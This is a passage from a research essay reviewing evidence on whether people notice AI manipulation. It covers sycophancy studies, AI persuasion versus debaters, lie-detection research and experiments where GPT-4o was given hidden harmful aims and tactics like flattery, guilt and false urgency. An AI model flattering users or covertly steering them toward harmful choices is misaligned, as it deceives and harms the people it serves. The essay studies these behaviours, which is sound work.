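The team then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot afterwards rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those given a critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and they trusted their chatbot more. The size of these differences is hard to interpret because the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap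 may come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and without a neutral chatbot for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much.

Users did not seem to regard the flattery as bias. In the 2025 preprint of the same research, people used words such as "objective" and "fair" for the flattering chatbot about as often as others did for the critical one. This may matter, because in a related experiment with imagined quarrels, flattering advice influenced people more if they thought its source was objective. It made no significant difference whether they believed a person or an AI system had written the advice.

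*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found, in three experiments with 3,285 people, that participants in political conversations saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Someone who treats disagreement as a sign of bias will therefore see a flattering chatbot as less biased than an honest one. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and made them more certain, mainly because the chatbot gave them facts on only one side. They enjoyed the conversation because the chatbot validated them.

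People can notice flattery if it is strong and someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), chatbots instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on every aspect of sycophancy it measured. People disliked obsequiousness, but excitement was associated with a good opinion of the chatbot. A user may therefore notice the enthusiasm and mistake it for warmth.

Some people want a chatbot's warmth and know that it isn't the same as good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to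 say theirs gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called theirs the most objective.

In other cases, users notice the effect of the flattery but blame themselves for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a technical problem with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because they had asked irrelevant questions. Another noticed that it only confirmed what they already thought, and blamed this on not having asked it for alternatives.

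The most recent of these experiments found smaller effects on what people think and do. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without these instructions. In the first test, when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version still answered correctly 82% of the time, the version without instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with the model and 198 sought feedback on emails they had written, each using one version.

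People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But those who got a flattering version changed their opinions no more often than anyone else, and their finished emails were no worse. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. The strongly sycophantic version was no more popular than the ordinary one. Perhaps ordinary models, after years of training on people's approval, already flatter people about as much as they will reward.

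### Images that tilt a choice

Most people know they are susceptible to flattery. Dai was more worried about weaknesses that nobody knows about, the human equivalent of an image classifier's vulnerability to altered images. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* describes the closest experimental evidence, which comes from vision.

The researchers showed people two pictures, neither of which contained a cat, and asked which looked more like one. They had altered one picture so that image classifiers would label it a cat and the other so that classifiers would label it a truck. Even when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps on a 256-level brightness scale, people chose the "cat" picture about 52 to 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger alterations had larger effects.

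The researchers tuned these pictures on a group of image classifiers, not on people, but some of the effect carried over to human viewers. This supports premise 3, because it means someone can find a human weakness by searching for it in a machine that stands in for a human. A reward model is also such a stand-in, and the answers that Wen and colleagues tuned to score well on one misled real people.

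But the effect was far weaker on people than on machines. The same technique can make a classifier confidently label a bear as a truck, but nobody in the experiment came to believe they were looking at a cat. They had to choose between two pictures when neither answer was right, so even a tiny influence could decide their choice. Sohl-Dickstein took the result as a reason to worry about "manipulative superstimuli", such as video made to captivate one particular person. He may be right to worry, but the experiment is weak evidence about arguments. A woman deciding where to put £8,000 can reread the chatbot's argument, sleep on it, or show it to a friend, and by then a slight bias in her first impression may have gone. If the technique affects people's choices at all, it will most likely affect those they make quickly and don't care much about.

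### The case that people are hard to fool

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues gave a general reason to doubt premise 3. People learn much of what they know from others, whose interests often differ from their own. If speakers could easily deceive listeners, listening would do more harm than good, and over many generations people would have stopped paying attention to one another. Since they still listen, they must have ways of filtering what they hear.

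Sperber and colleagues describe two kinds of check. Listeners consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means well, and even small children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before. Listeners also consider whether the content fits with what they already believe. Neither check requires constant suspicion. Similarly, people walking quickly through a crowd trust others not to bump into them, but would notice at once if somebody veered towards them.

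Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, extended the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier thinks that people accept surprising information by evaluating reasons and sources, so when tiredness or distraction impairs that evaluation, they tend to fall back on what they already thought. This contradicts the common assumption that a tired or distracted listener will believe anything. On this view, people more often err by trusting too little than by trusting too much. Mercier also argues that mass persuasion mostly fails unless it tells people what they are already inclined to believe. For example, Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism in parts of Germany where it had long been common, but seems to have backfired where it had not.

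Mercier also argues that people who accept absurd claims seldom act on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a gun, but other believers did little more than leave bad reviews. People would normally do more if they really thought that children were being held nearby. If Mercier is right, we may learn little about what people will do from changes in their survey answers.

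Research on political campaigns has also found small effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. An advert changed a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about one point on a scale of 0 to 100. The effects were similarly small for different kinds of advert and viewer, so no large group of viewers was easily swayed.

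These are good reasons to doubt that a few clever sentences can make most people believe anything. They are less reassuring about flattery, which passes both of Sperber's checks because it fits what the user already thinks and, as the sycophancy experiments suggest, users often think its source is fair. Mercier could reply that flattery changes very little, since it only confirms existing views. But someone who already half believes that a quarrel wasn't his fault can do real damage once he is sure of it.

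The evolutionary argument also covers only the conditions in which vigilance developed. People learned to judge speakers they would meet again, who had a reputation to lose and who had no record of what had worked on thousands of other listeners. A chatbot differs in all of these respects. Sperber and colleagues' reasoning shows that listening has benefited people on average in the past, but it could still serve them poorly in a new setting.

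### Chatbots against champion debaters

Political adverts are also a weak test of what a persuader can do in a long conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of persuader they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals,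 had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Belief shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

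For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI persuader and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length and speed, which links its advantage to how much information it could provide.

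The fourth experiment partly addresses Mercier's objection about survey answers, because it measured what people did with real money. Participants talked to an AI persuader or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI persuader by about 21p. But £1 is a small sum, and people may guard their savings more carefully.

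The effects on opinion also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI persuaders' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The difference in donations had disappeared too.

The immediate effect is about ten times what Coppock and colleagues found for an advert, but the comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage. Most voters in 2016 already had firm opinions about the presidential candidates, while few people have thought hard about any given policy proposal. The people who talked to the chatbot had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to spend a quarter of an hour talking to its chatbot. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since people may ignore most attempts to influence them and still be quite easy to persuade once they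 are paying attention. Many users don't need to be persuaded to talk to a chatbot, because they start the conversation themselves when they ask it for advice.

### Does persuasion need a weakness?

A persuader can change people's minds without exploiting a weakness. Sperber and Mercier would expect people to respond to good arguments. If the AI persuaders had more good arguments, the participants' vigilance was working as it should.

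This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far people's views shifted. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying or making things up when a larger share of the claims was false. They responded to what looked like evidence without being able to tell whether it was. This is an ordinary weakness, since nobody can look up dozens of facts during a 14-minute chat. It is closer to the problem faced by the evaluators who had three minutes to check an answer than to a hidden flaw in human psychology.

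United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a modelling study in which researchers found that even a perfect reasoner could spiral into delusion when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. They modelled an "Ideal Bayesian", an imaginary person who always updates her beliefs correctly when she gets new evidence. She suggests an idea to the chatbot, becomes more confident when it agrees, and returns with a bolder version, which it also approves.

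A simplified example shows how sound reasoning can lead someone astray. Suppose the woman with £8,000 thinks there is a 50% chance that putting it all into one company's shares is a good plan. She assumes that the chatbot praises 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. Praise is then twice as likely if the plan is good, so after one compliment she should put the chance at 67%. After three compliments that she treats as independent, she should put it at 89%. But if the chatbot praises every plan, its compliments are not evidence about this one, and the chance is still 50%.

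Her arithmetic is correct at every step, and she could make this mistake without being vain. She is wrong about how the chatbot responds to people with bad plans, and she can't learn that by thinking harder about her own plan. She might find out by proposing the opposite plan in a new conversation. If the chatbot calls that plan bold and well thought out too, she can ignore both compliments.

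## How well people detect lies and machine-made content

Premise 4 of the asymmetry argument is that people won't reliably notice when an AI system exploits their weaknesses. Most of what psychologists know about noticing deception comes from experiments, dating back to at least 1941, in which people lie to each other. The results are very consistent, but most come from an unusual situation in which someone has about a minute to decide whether a stranger is lying.

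### Judging strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges, none of whom had special training or technical aids. In a typical experiment, 16 people each made one statement lasting just under a minute, and about 40 judges who had never met them decided whether each statement was true. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

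The judges were right 54% of the time. They accepted 61% of the true statements and caught 48% of the lies. Their average sensitivity (d′) was only 0.24, compared with 1.09 for Anna in the earlier example. Groups that caught more lies also tended to doubt more truths, so the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were.

The judges rejected nearly half of the lies, so these figures don't show that people will believe anything they are told. Bond and DePaulo point out that lies seemed less honest than truths by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger difference than most effects in social psychology. That difference was still too small to be of much use in deciding whether a particular statement was a lie.

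Bond and DePaulo found similar accuracy for high-stakes lies and for judgements by long-term acquaintances, although critics of this research have long argued that laboratory lies are too trivial. Paying judges doesn't seem to make them accurate either, despite critics' argument that they have no reason to try hard. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students at the University of California, San Diego, recorded 200 videos in which they described a news event truthfully or falsely. Viewers could earn money for judging the videos correctly, but they did little better than chance.

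### Why watching the speaker helps so little

People all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact, according to Levine (2018), a communication researcher who doubts such signs are of much use. DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of deception in 2003 and found that nearly three-quarters had no connection with lying.

Bond and DePaulo think people have a mistaken idea of what liars are like. People expect a liar to be ashamed and afraid of exposure, but Bond and DePaulo think most liars easily excuse their own lies and feel little guilt. Honest people may look anxious because they badly want to be believed. In studies that used silent video, judges thought 54% of speakers were truthful when the speakers had no special reason to care about being believed, and 47% when they did. Wanting to be believed made speakers look dishonest whether or not they were lying, but it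 didn't make them sound dishonest.

Judges who saw only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, about chance. Those who only heard the speaker reached 53%, and those who both saw and heard the speaker reached 54%. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video and about as well as people who could see and hear the speaker, so most of the useful information was in the words.

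Even perfect knowledge of the signs of lying might not help people much. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) considered whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because there are too few good ones. Across 153 groups of judges, people were especially likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent. But the signs that influenced judges most also tended to be more informative, which suggests that people's instincts are reasonable and the signs are weak.

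Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, adds that people judge a speaker's whole manner rather than one sign at a time. Some speakers are easy to read because they seem honest when telling the truth and shifty when lying. Others are smooth liars or awkward truth-tellers, and nearly everyone misjudges them. In a large enough sample, the two groups almost cancel out, leaving accuracy slightly above chance. Levine says others might misjudge him because he has no visual memory. He can't honestly describe what an event looked like, so a listener who expects visual detail from an honest witness might think he is lying.

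### Professionals, "wizards" and confidence

Job experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found that police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals were no better than non-experts at telling lies from truths in 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements. In the wider set of studies, the professionals called slightly fewer statements true (52%, against 56% for non-experts), which may reflect how often people lie to them at work.

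The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman believed that averages like these hide a few people who are unusually good at detecting lies. They tested about 20,000 people and identified 50 "truth wizards", who could spot deception at least 80% of the time. O'Sullivan also thought this skill could be specialised. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, she and Ekman found that some police officers readily spotted lies about crimes, and some psychotherapists lies about feelings.

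A few people will do very well on any short test by luck. If 20,000 people guessed on a test with 20 questions, about 118 of them would score 80% or more. On average, fewer than one of those 118 would do so again on a second test, so telling talent from luck requires repeated testing. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal argued in 2007 that chance could explain the wizards' scores, and that nobody had presented convincing evidence of such a talent. O'Sullivan replied that they had criticised an account of the early stages of an unfinished project. Gary Bond, a different researcher, later used a stricter procedure with 234 students and law enforcement officers and found two who were exceptionally accurate.

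A few gifted people may therefore exist, but by O'Sullivan and Ekman's own count they are only one person in 400. Finding them could help a police force choose interviewers, but it doesn't help the woman with £8,000, who has to rely on her own judgement and would probably not know if it were unusually bad. People generally overestimate how well they can detect lies, as Levine (2022) notes in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, so feeling sure that an adviser is honest isn't a good reason to skip checking.

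Speakers also overestimate how well others can tell whether they are lying. The students who recorded the news videos expected viewers to believe 67% of their true accounts and 51% of their false ones, but viewers performed near chance at telling them apart. This mistake may discourage some people from lying.

### Why people believe by default

Levine thinks most experiments overstate how often people detect lies in daily life, because asking people whether a statement is a lie makes them consider a possibility they would otherwise have ignored. According to his truth-default theory, people assume others are being honest unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie. Without such a trigger, it never occurs to them that a statement might be false, so they believe it without weighing it up.

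His favourite evidence comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant pretends to be another participant. The real participants almost never suspect this, so without a prompt their accuracy at detecting the deception is close to zero, not 54%.

Levine at first saw this trust as lazy thinking but later decided it was sensible. He explains on his website that he chose the word "default" partly because "bias" sounded too negative. Conversation would hardly work if people had to verify everything, and most people are honest most of the time. When lies are rare, believing everyone gives more correct answers than trying to spot liars. The table applies Bond and DePaulo's average rates (61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies judged correctly) to different mixtures of true and false statements.

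| Share of statements that are true | Correct verdicts by an average judge | Correct verdicts by someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 10% | 49% | 10% |

Suppose that 5% of statements are lies. Out of 1,000 statements, the average judge would catch 24 of the 50 lies but would also mistake 367 of the 950 true statements for lies. Only about 6% of the statements she called lies would be lies, compared with about 4% of those she called honest. She would therefore learn almost nothing from her verdicts beyond what the base rate had already told her.

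This defence of trust has two weaknesses. It counts all mistakes equally, but believing one lie about a pension can do far more harm than doubting a hundred true remarks about the weather. It also assumes that liars are spread at random across settings, whereas Bond and DePaulo expect them to choose those where people are most trusting, if they can.

General suspicion doesn't make people much better at telling lies from truths. In a 1990 experiment, Steven McCornack and Levine warned people that they might be hearing lies. The warning made them less trusting, but they still judged most statements to be true. Later work by Levine and colleagues found that suspicion helps people catch lies but also makes them misjudge truths, by about the same amount, so overall accuracy barely changes when half the statements are lies. Anna's results after her warning followed a similar pattern.

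In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020), Stel and colleagues reported that people they had made distrustful rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Stel and colleagues thought that distrust made people rely more on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this, because the behaviours people associate with lying are mostly uninformative, and relying on them should lower accuracy to chance, not far below it. He suspects that the speakers in the study were unusual. His explanation seems more likely, given how many other studies have found accuracy slightly above chance.

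According to a rival account, the Adaptive Lie Detector theory, people don't automatically believe what they hear. When they can't tell much from the speaker, they rely on what they know about the situation, and since most people are usually honest, they usually end up trusting. The two theories make similar predictions for everyday conversation but different ones for situations where lying becomes common. If the Adaptive Lie Detector theory is right, customers who learn that many financial chatbots earn commission should trust all of them less. Levine's theory implies that customers may know this and still not think of it during a friendly chat about inflation, unless something reminds them.

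### How people find out in practice

When Park and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had discovered a lie outside the laboratory, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. Experiments remove nearly all opportunities to find out in these ways. Bond and DePaulo, whose figures rest on such experiments, caution that judges in this research have to decide on the spot, can't look anything up, and don't know what the speaker stands to gain.

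Knowing what a speaker stands to gain can make a large difference. Bond and DePaulo mention research in which jurors gave less weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert had received a fee. The jurors could do this without reading the expert's face or deciding whether he was lying. Similarly, if the woman with the savings learned that the bank earned a large fee from the fund, she could discount the chatbot's recommendation without finding fault in what it told her.

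Levine argues that when people can check facts, consider motives and draw on what they already know, they detect lies much better than the usual experiments suggest. He advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner and listen to the content. He also advises them to investigate before the interview, so they can ask questions whose answers they can check, and to treat their verdict as provisional, because new evidence may discredit a story that first sounded plausible.

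Fraud victims' accounts partly support him. The editorial *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* describes a survey by Junger and colleagues of people who had lost money to fraud and people who had narrowly avoided it. Knowing about fraud had helped in roughly half of the near misses. Many of the victims thought they might have escaped if they had looked for more information or paid more attention. They gave these explanations after the event, so they may exaggerate the difference that more care would have made.

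The two bodies of evidence concern different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. People are poor at judging from a brief statement whether a stranger is lying, and much better at finding out whether a claim is true when they have time, evidence and a reason to look. But they may find out too late to undo the damage, and truth-default theory implies that many will never look because nothing makes them suspicious.

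### Machine-made images, audio and video

With synthetic media, people have to judge whether an image or recording is genuine. This is different from judging whether a speaker is honest, because a politician may lie in a genuine video and a charity may use a generated picture to illustrate a true story.

*As Good as a Coin Toss*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, asked 1,276 people to tell real images, video and audio from ones made with publicly available AI tools. The test imitated a social media feed, and participants weren't told how many of the items were synthetic. On average they were right 51.2% of the time. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound.

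As with lies, people leaned towards believing. They correctly classified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.09, even lower than for human lies. Someone who called every item real would have shown a stronger bias towards believing, but would have told the two kinds apart almost as well.

Sound helped a little. Two groups watched the same 30 videos from the study, and accuracy was 55.9% in the group with sound and 50.7% in the group without. But people did worse when a synthetic video had a genuine soundtrack (43.4%) than when both were synthetic (49%). One explanation is that fully synthetic clips have more places where flaws can appear, while a genuine voice makes a fake face more believable.

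People were right less often about pictures of human faces (46.6%) than about pictures of animals (51.7%) or landscapes (54.7%). The researchers suggest that viewers take in a face as a whole, so they may overlook small errors they would notice in a landscape. Older participants did worse than younger ones, especially with audio. People who said they knew a lot about synthetic media were right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for people who had never heard of it, a difference that could be due to chance.

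Earlier studies usually found higher accuracy for video and audio, though not for images. Some made the task easier by putting a real and a fake item side by side, allowing unlimited time, or telling people after each answer whether they were right. The coin-toss study was closer to how people scroll through a feed, but it left out captions and comments and gave participants no chance to check where an item came from. Its figures therefore measure how well people can judge by looking and listening alone. They are weak evidence of whether someone would believe a strange video of the prime minister after searching for it and finding no newspaper that mentioned it.

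Even that limited ability will probably decline, because the tools keep improving and the items people saw are already out of date. The asymmetry argument looks strong here, because a developer can remove a visible flaw, such as badly drawn hands, from every future image, and everyone who had learned to look for that flaw then has to find another. People with a lot of practice may keep up for a while, but ordinary viewers seem to have little advantage left.

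### Text that nobody suspects

Text contains fewer clues than video, and readers looking for a human author usually think they have found one. In Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI* (2026), 251 judges compared pairs of opinion pieces and chose the one "written by a human". Both writers in each pair had used the same chatbot, but only one had seen a warning about AI-detection software. Most writers had pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged. Judges picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although the two groups' texts didn't differ on any feature that Tabach measured. With only 41 texts, a few that read more naturally by chance could have produced this result. The study doesn't show how well people tell human text from AI text, because people wrote hardly any of it.

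Unlike Tabach's judges, readers in daily life don't know to look for a machine. Zhu and Molnar's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) tested whether they suspect one anyway. In the first experiment, 647 Americans read an email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a nanny's job application. One group learned that the sender had written it, a second that a chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. A fourth group learned nothing about how it was written, as with most emails. Everyone then rated the sender on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness.

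People who knew that a chatbot had written the email thought much less of the sender. People who were told nothing about who wrote it rated the sender as highly as those who knew that a person had. If many of them had suspected a chatbot, their ratings should have been lower. Ratings measure suspicion only indirectly, but asking readers whether a machine had written the email would have put the idea into their heads. Even people explicitly reminded that the email might be AI-generated gave ratings closer to those for human writing than to those for chatbot writing.

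Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and different messages, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that readers who were told nothing about AI use assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a human writer would. People who often used AI to write their own messages were no more suspicious of other people's, which surprised Molnar.

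Truth-default theory would predict this, since nothing in a friendly email prompts people to ask who wrote it. The case for trusting by default depends on the default usually being right, but the assumption that a person wrote a message becomes less reliable as more people use chatbots to write to one another. If heavy users of AI don't adjust that assumption when they read other people's messages, experience with AI alone may not correct it.

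People do become suspicious in some settings. Molnar says that many university teachers are now so alert to AI writing that some see it in work students wrote themselves, and students have sued colleges over accusations of AI use. Teachers have a reason for suspicion that other readers lack, because they know that students have a motive to use AI and that many do. Molnar and Zhu now want to find out whether high stakes or a bad experience would make other people more vigilant. Their participants judged imaginary senders and had nothing to lose, whereas someone hiring a real nanny might think harder about who wrote the application.

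### From human liars to chatbots

A chatbot doesn't blush, fidget or avoid eye contact, but those are weak signs of lying in humans too, and judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker. The more important difference may be that some human liars are easy for almost everyone to spot. A company can test many versions of its chatbot and keep the one that customers trust most, so its customers may never meet the equivalent of a bad liar. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training similarly made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators.

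A chatbot user takes part in the conversation, whereas most judges in lie-detection research only watched one. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who had talked to the speaker judged 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for people who watched the speaker talk to somebody else. Experiments that compared the two groups directly also found that conversation partners were more trusting, though they were not significantly worse at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo think this is because people dislike implying that the person in front of them is a liar. Users may feel less awkward about doubting a machine, so the effect could be weaker with chatbots.

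Bond and DePaulo suggest that people's abilities to lie and to detect lies may have reached a balance. If people were much better at lying, honesty would be less common, and if they were much better at detecting lies, few would bother to lie. Nothing ensures that this balance will last when one side changes quickly. A fraudster who once had time to target ten people a day can use a chatbot to target thousands, so fraud could be profitable even if people became somewhat better at spotting it.

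The 54% figure does not measure how often people would notice manipulation by a chatbot. Even if the woman with the savings could detect every lie and all AI text, she would not discover the bank's secret instruction. Neither kind of experiment asked people to work out a hidden aim like that.

The ways people discover lies in ordinary life are more useful to her. She can ask how the bank makes money from the fund, look up the fund's past losses and compare its fees with those of other funds. None of this requires her to judge whether the chatbot seems sincere. If the chatbot is merely sycophantic, she can still check the plan itself. Other people may find it harder to warn her, because nobody else sees the conversation and another customer may have received different advice. But she can show a friend exactly what the chatbot wrote, which people can rarely do with a lie told in person.

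## Whether users notice when an AI steers them

Since 2025, several research teams have given chatbots a hidden aim and let people ask them for advice. Asking such a chatbot for advice is much closer to the savings case than judging a stranger's statement on video. But the teams measured how much the chatbots influenced people more thoroughly than what people noticed, so the evidence about noticing is more limited than the large samples suggest.

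### A shopping adviser with a favourite product

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 Chinese and English speakers play a user with a problem and four possible answers. About half dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest with personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. One answer suited the user's needs and the other three were harmful in some way. Among the purchases, for example, one product probably didn't exist, one exceeded the user's budget, and one had a low price but required a costly subscription. For each of three problems, participants rated the four answers from 1 to 10, talked to a chatbot for about ten turns, and rated the answers again.

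All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o but had different instructions. A neutral chatbot served the user's interests. A second had a hidden aim, set out as a points system. It earned 100 points for persuading the user to choose one particular harmful answer, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best one. A third had the same aim and a list of 11 psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

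| Chatbot | Harmful moves, purchases | Harmful moves, personal problems | People who mentioned an ulterior motive, purchases | People who mentioned an ulterior motive, personal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0 of 40 | 1 of 39 |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5 of 38 | 3 of 37 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 11 of 38 | 4 of 41 |

A harmful move meant giving up the best answer for a harmful one, or switching from one harmful answer to another. The hidden aim clearly made such moves more common, but the comparison with the neutral chatbot somewhat overstates its effect, because the neutral chatbot also gave good advice that the other users did not receive. About 30% of decisions by the neutral chatbot's users moved towards the best answer.

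The last two columns come from an open question about participants' overall impressions. Participants were not asked about ulterior motives, but 23 of the 154 (15%) whose chatbot had a hidden aim raised the subject, compared with 1 of the 79 who had a neutral chatbot.

Most people said nothing about being steered, but those who voiced a suspicion were nearly always right. Taken at face value, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2, compared with 0.24 in the lie-detection experiments, though only two more false alarms would have cut the estimate to about 0.7. Still, the pattern looks more like a strong response bias towards trust than an inability to tell the chatbots apart.

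An open-ended question also captures only the suspicions that people think worth writing down. A direct question would probably have revealed more, but it might have caused some of them, as truth-default theory implies.

People mentioned ulterior motives more often after discussing purchases (21% of those being steered) than after discussing personal problems (9%). Shoppers know that sellers want to sell, but it is harder to see who gains when someone gives up on a friendship. In this experiment nobody gained, so asking who profits from the advice would not have helped these users.

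Between 76% and 87% of people in the steered groups called their chatbot helpful. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because customers can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he is trying to influence them.

### What the list of tactics added

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's decisions. It may have made people more likely to suspect the chatbot, since the number in the purchase group who mentioned an ulterior motive rose from 5 to 11 out of 38, but chance could explain that rise.

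Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, even without established psychological strategies. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the chatbot that wasn't given a list of strategies was still given each user's personality traits and instructed to consider the weaknesses that went with them. GPT-4o's training data also presumably included a great deal about flattery and salesmanship, so the list may have added little.

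The chatbot mostly chose mild tactics. When it had the list, it tried to make the user associate the target with pleasure in 30% of its replies about purchases, and it diverted attention from a drawback in 23%. It used false urgency in 3% and guilt in 2%. In replies about personal problems, pleasant associations rose to 46% and guilt to 5%. A user watching for deadlines and guilt trips would have noticed very little of the steering, because most of it looked like enthusiasm.

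The experiment is little help in predicting who will be steered. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful moves in purchases. But they checked 27 characteristics in each of the two groups, and only two of the 54 results were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. People's initial confidence in their choice made no detectable difference either.

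### Everyday questions with a hidden aim

The study by Shen and colleagues, whose investment question appeared earlier, was larger. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they report on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each chose their own everyday question, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated a related statement before and after.

Some chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, some had a prosocial one, and some had none. If the user felt lonely, for example, a harmful aim was to make her rely on the chatbot, and a prosocial one was to encourage her to seek support from other people. Half the chatbots received a profile of the user covering age, work, personality, moral values and life goals. The table shows the average belief shift in points. For chatbots with a hidden aim, the shift is measured towards that aim.

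| Chatbot's aim | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial hidden aim | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| No hidden aim | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Chatbots with a hidden harmful aim moved people about 10 points, about 8.6 more than a chatbot with no hidden aim. That is somewhat less than the roughly 13 points AI persuaders achieved in the British policy debates. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so some people moved much further than the average while others didn't move or moved in the opposite direction.

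The prosocial chatbots had no detectable effect, even though they had the same instructions to conceal their aim and could choose from the same tactics. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already agreed with the prosocial position, so their beliefs could not shift much further. The harmful chatbots, by contrast, pushed people towards beliefs they had initially resisted. If this explanation is right, harmful aims aren't inherently more persuasive, and a chatbot trying to talk people out of a harmful belief might be just as effective.

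Some of the movement may also have been reasonable. The statement for lonely users was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Someone who has just had a comforting conversation with a chatbot has a little evidence for that, whatever the chatbot's goal was.

The profiles made no significant difference. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot needs only a few personal facts to find the right argument for each person. It is weaker evidence about a system that remembers months of conversations, because a personality questionnaire doesn't record which arguments have worked on someone before.

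### Software that looks for manipulation

Software might detect manipulation that users miss. Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods for judging manipulation or persuasion on all 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved, in either direction. These methods use an AI model to rate a text, for instance for truthfulness, or to classify whether it contains manipulation.

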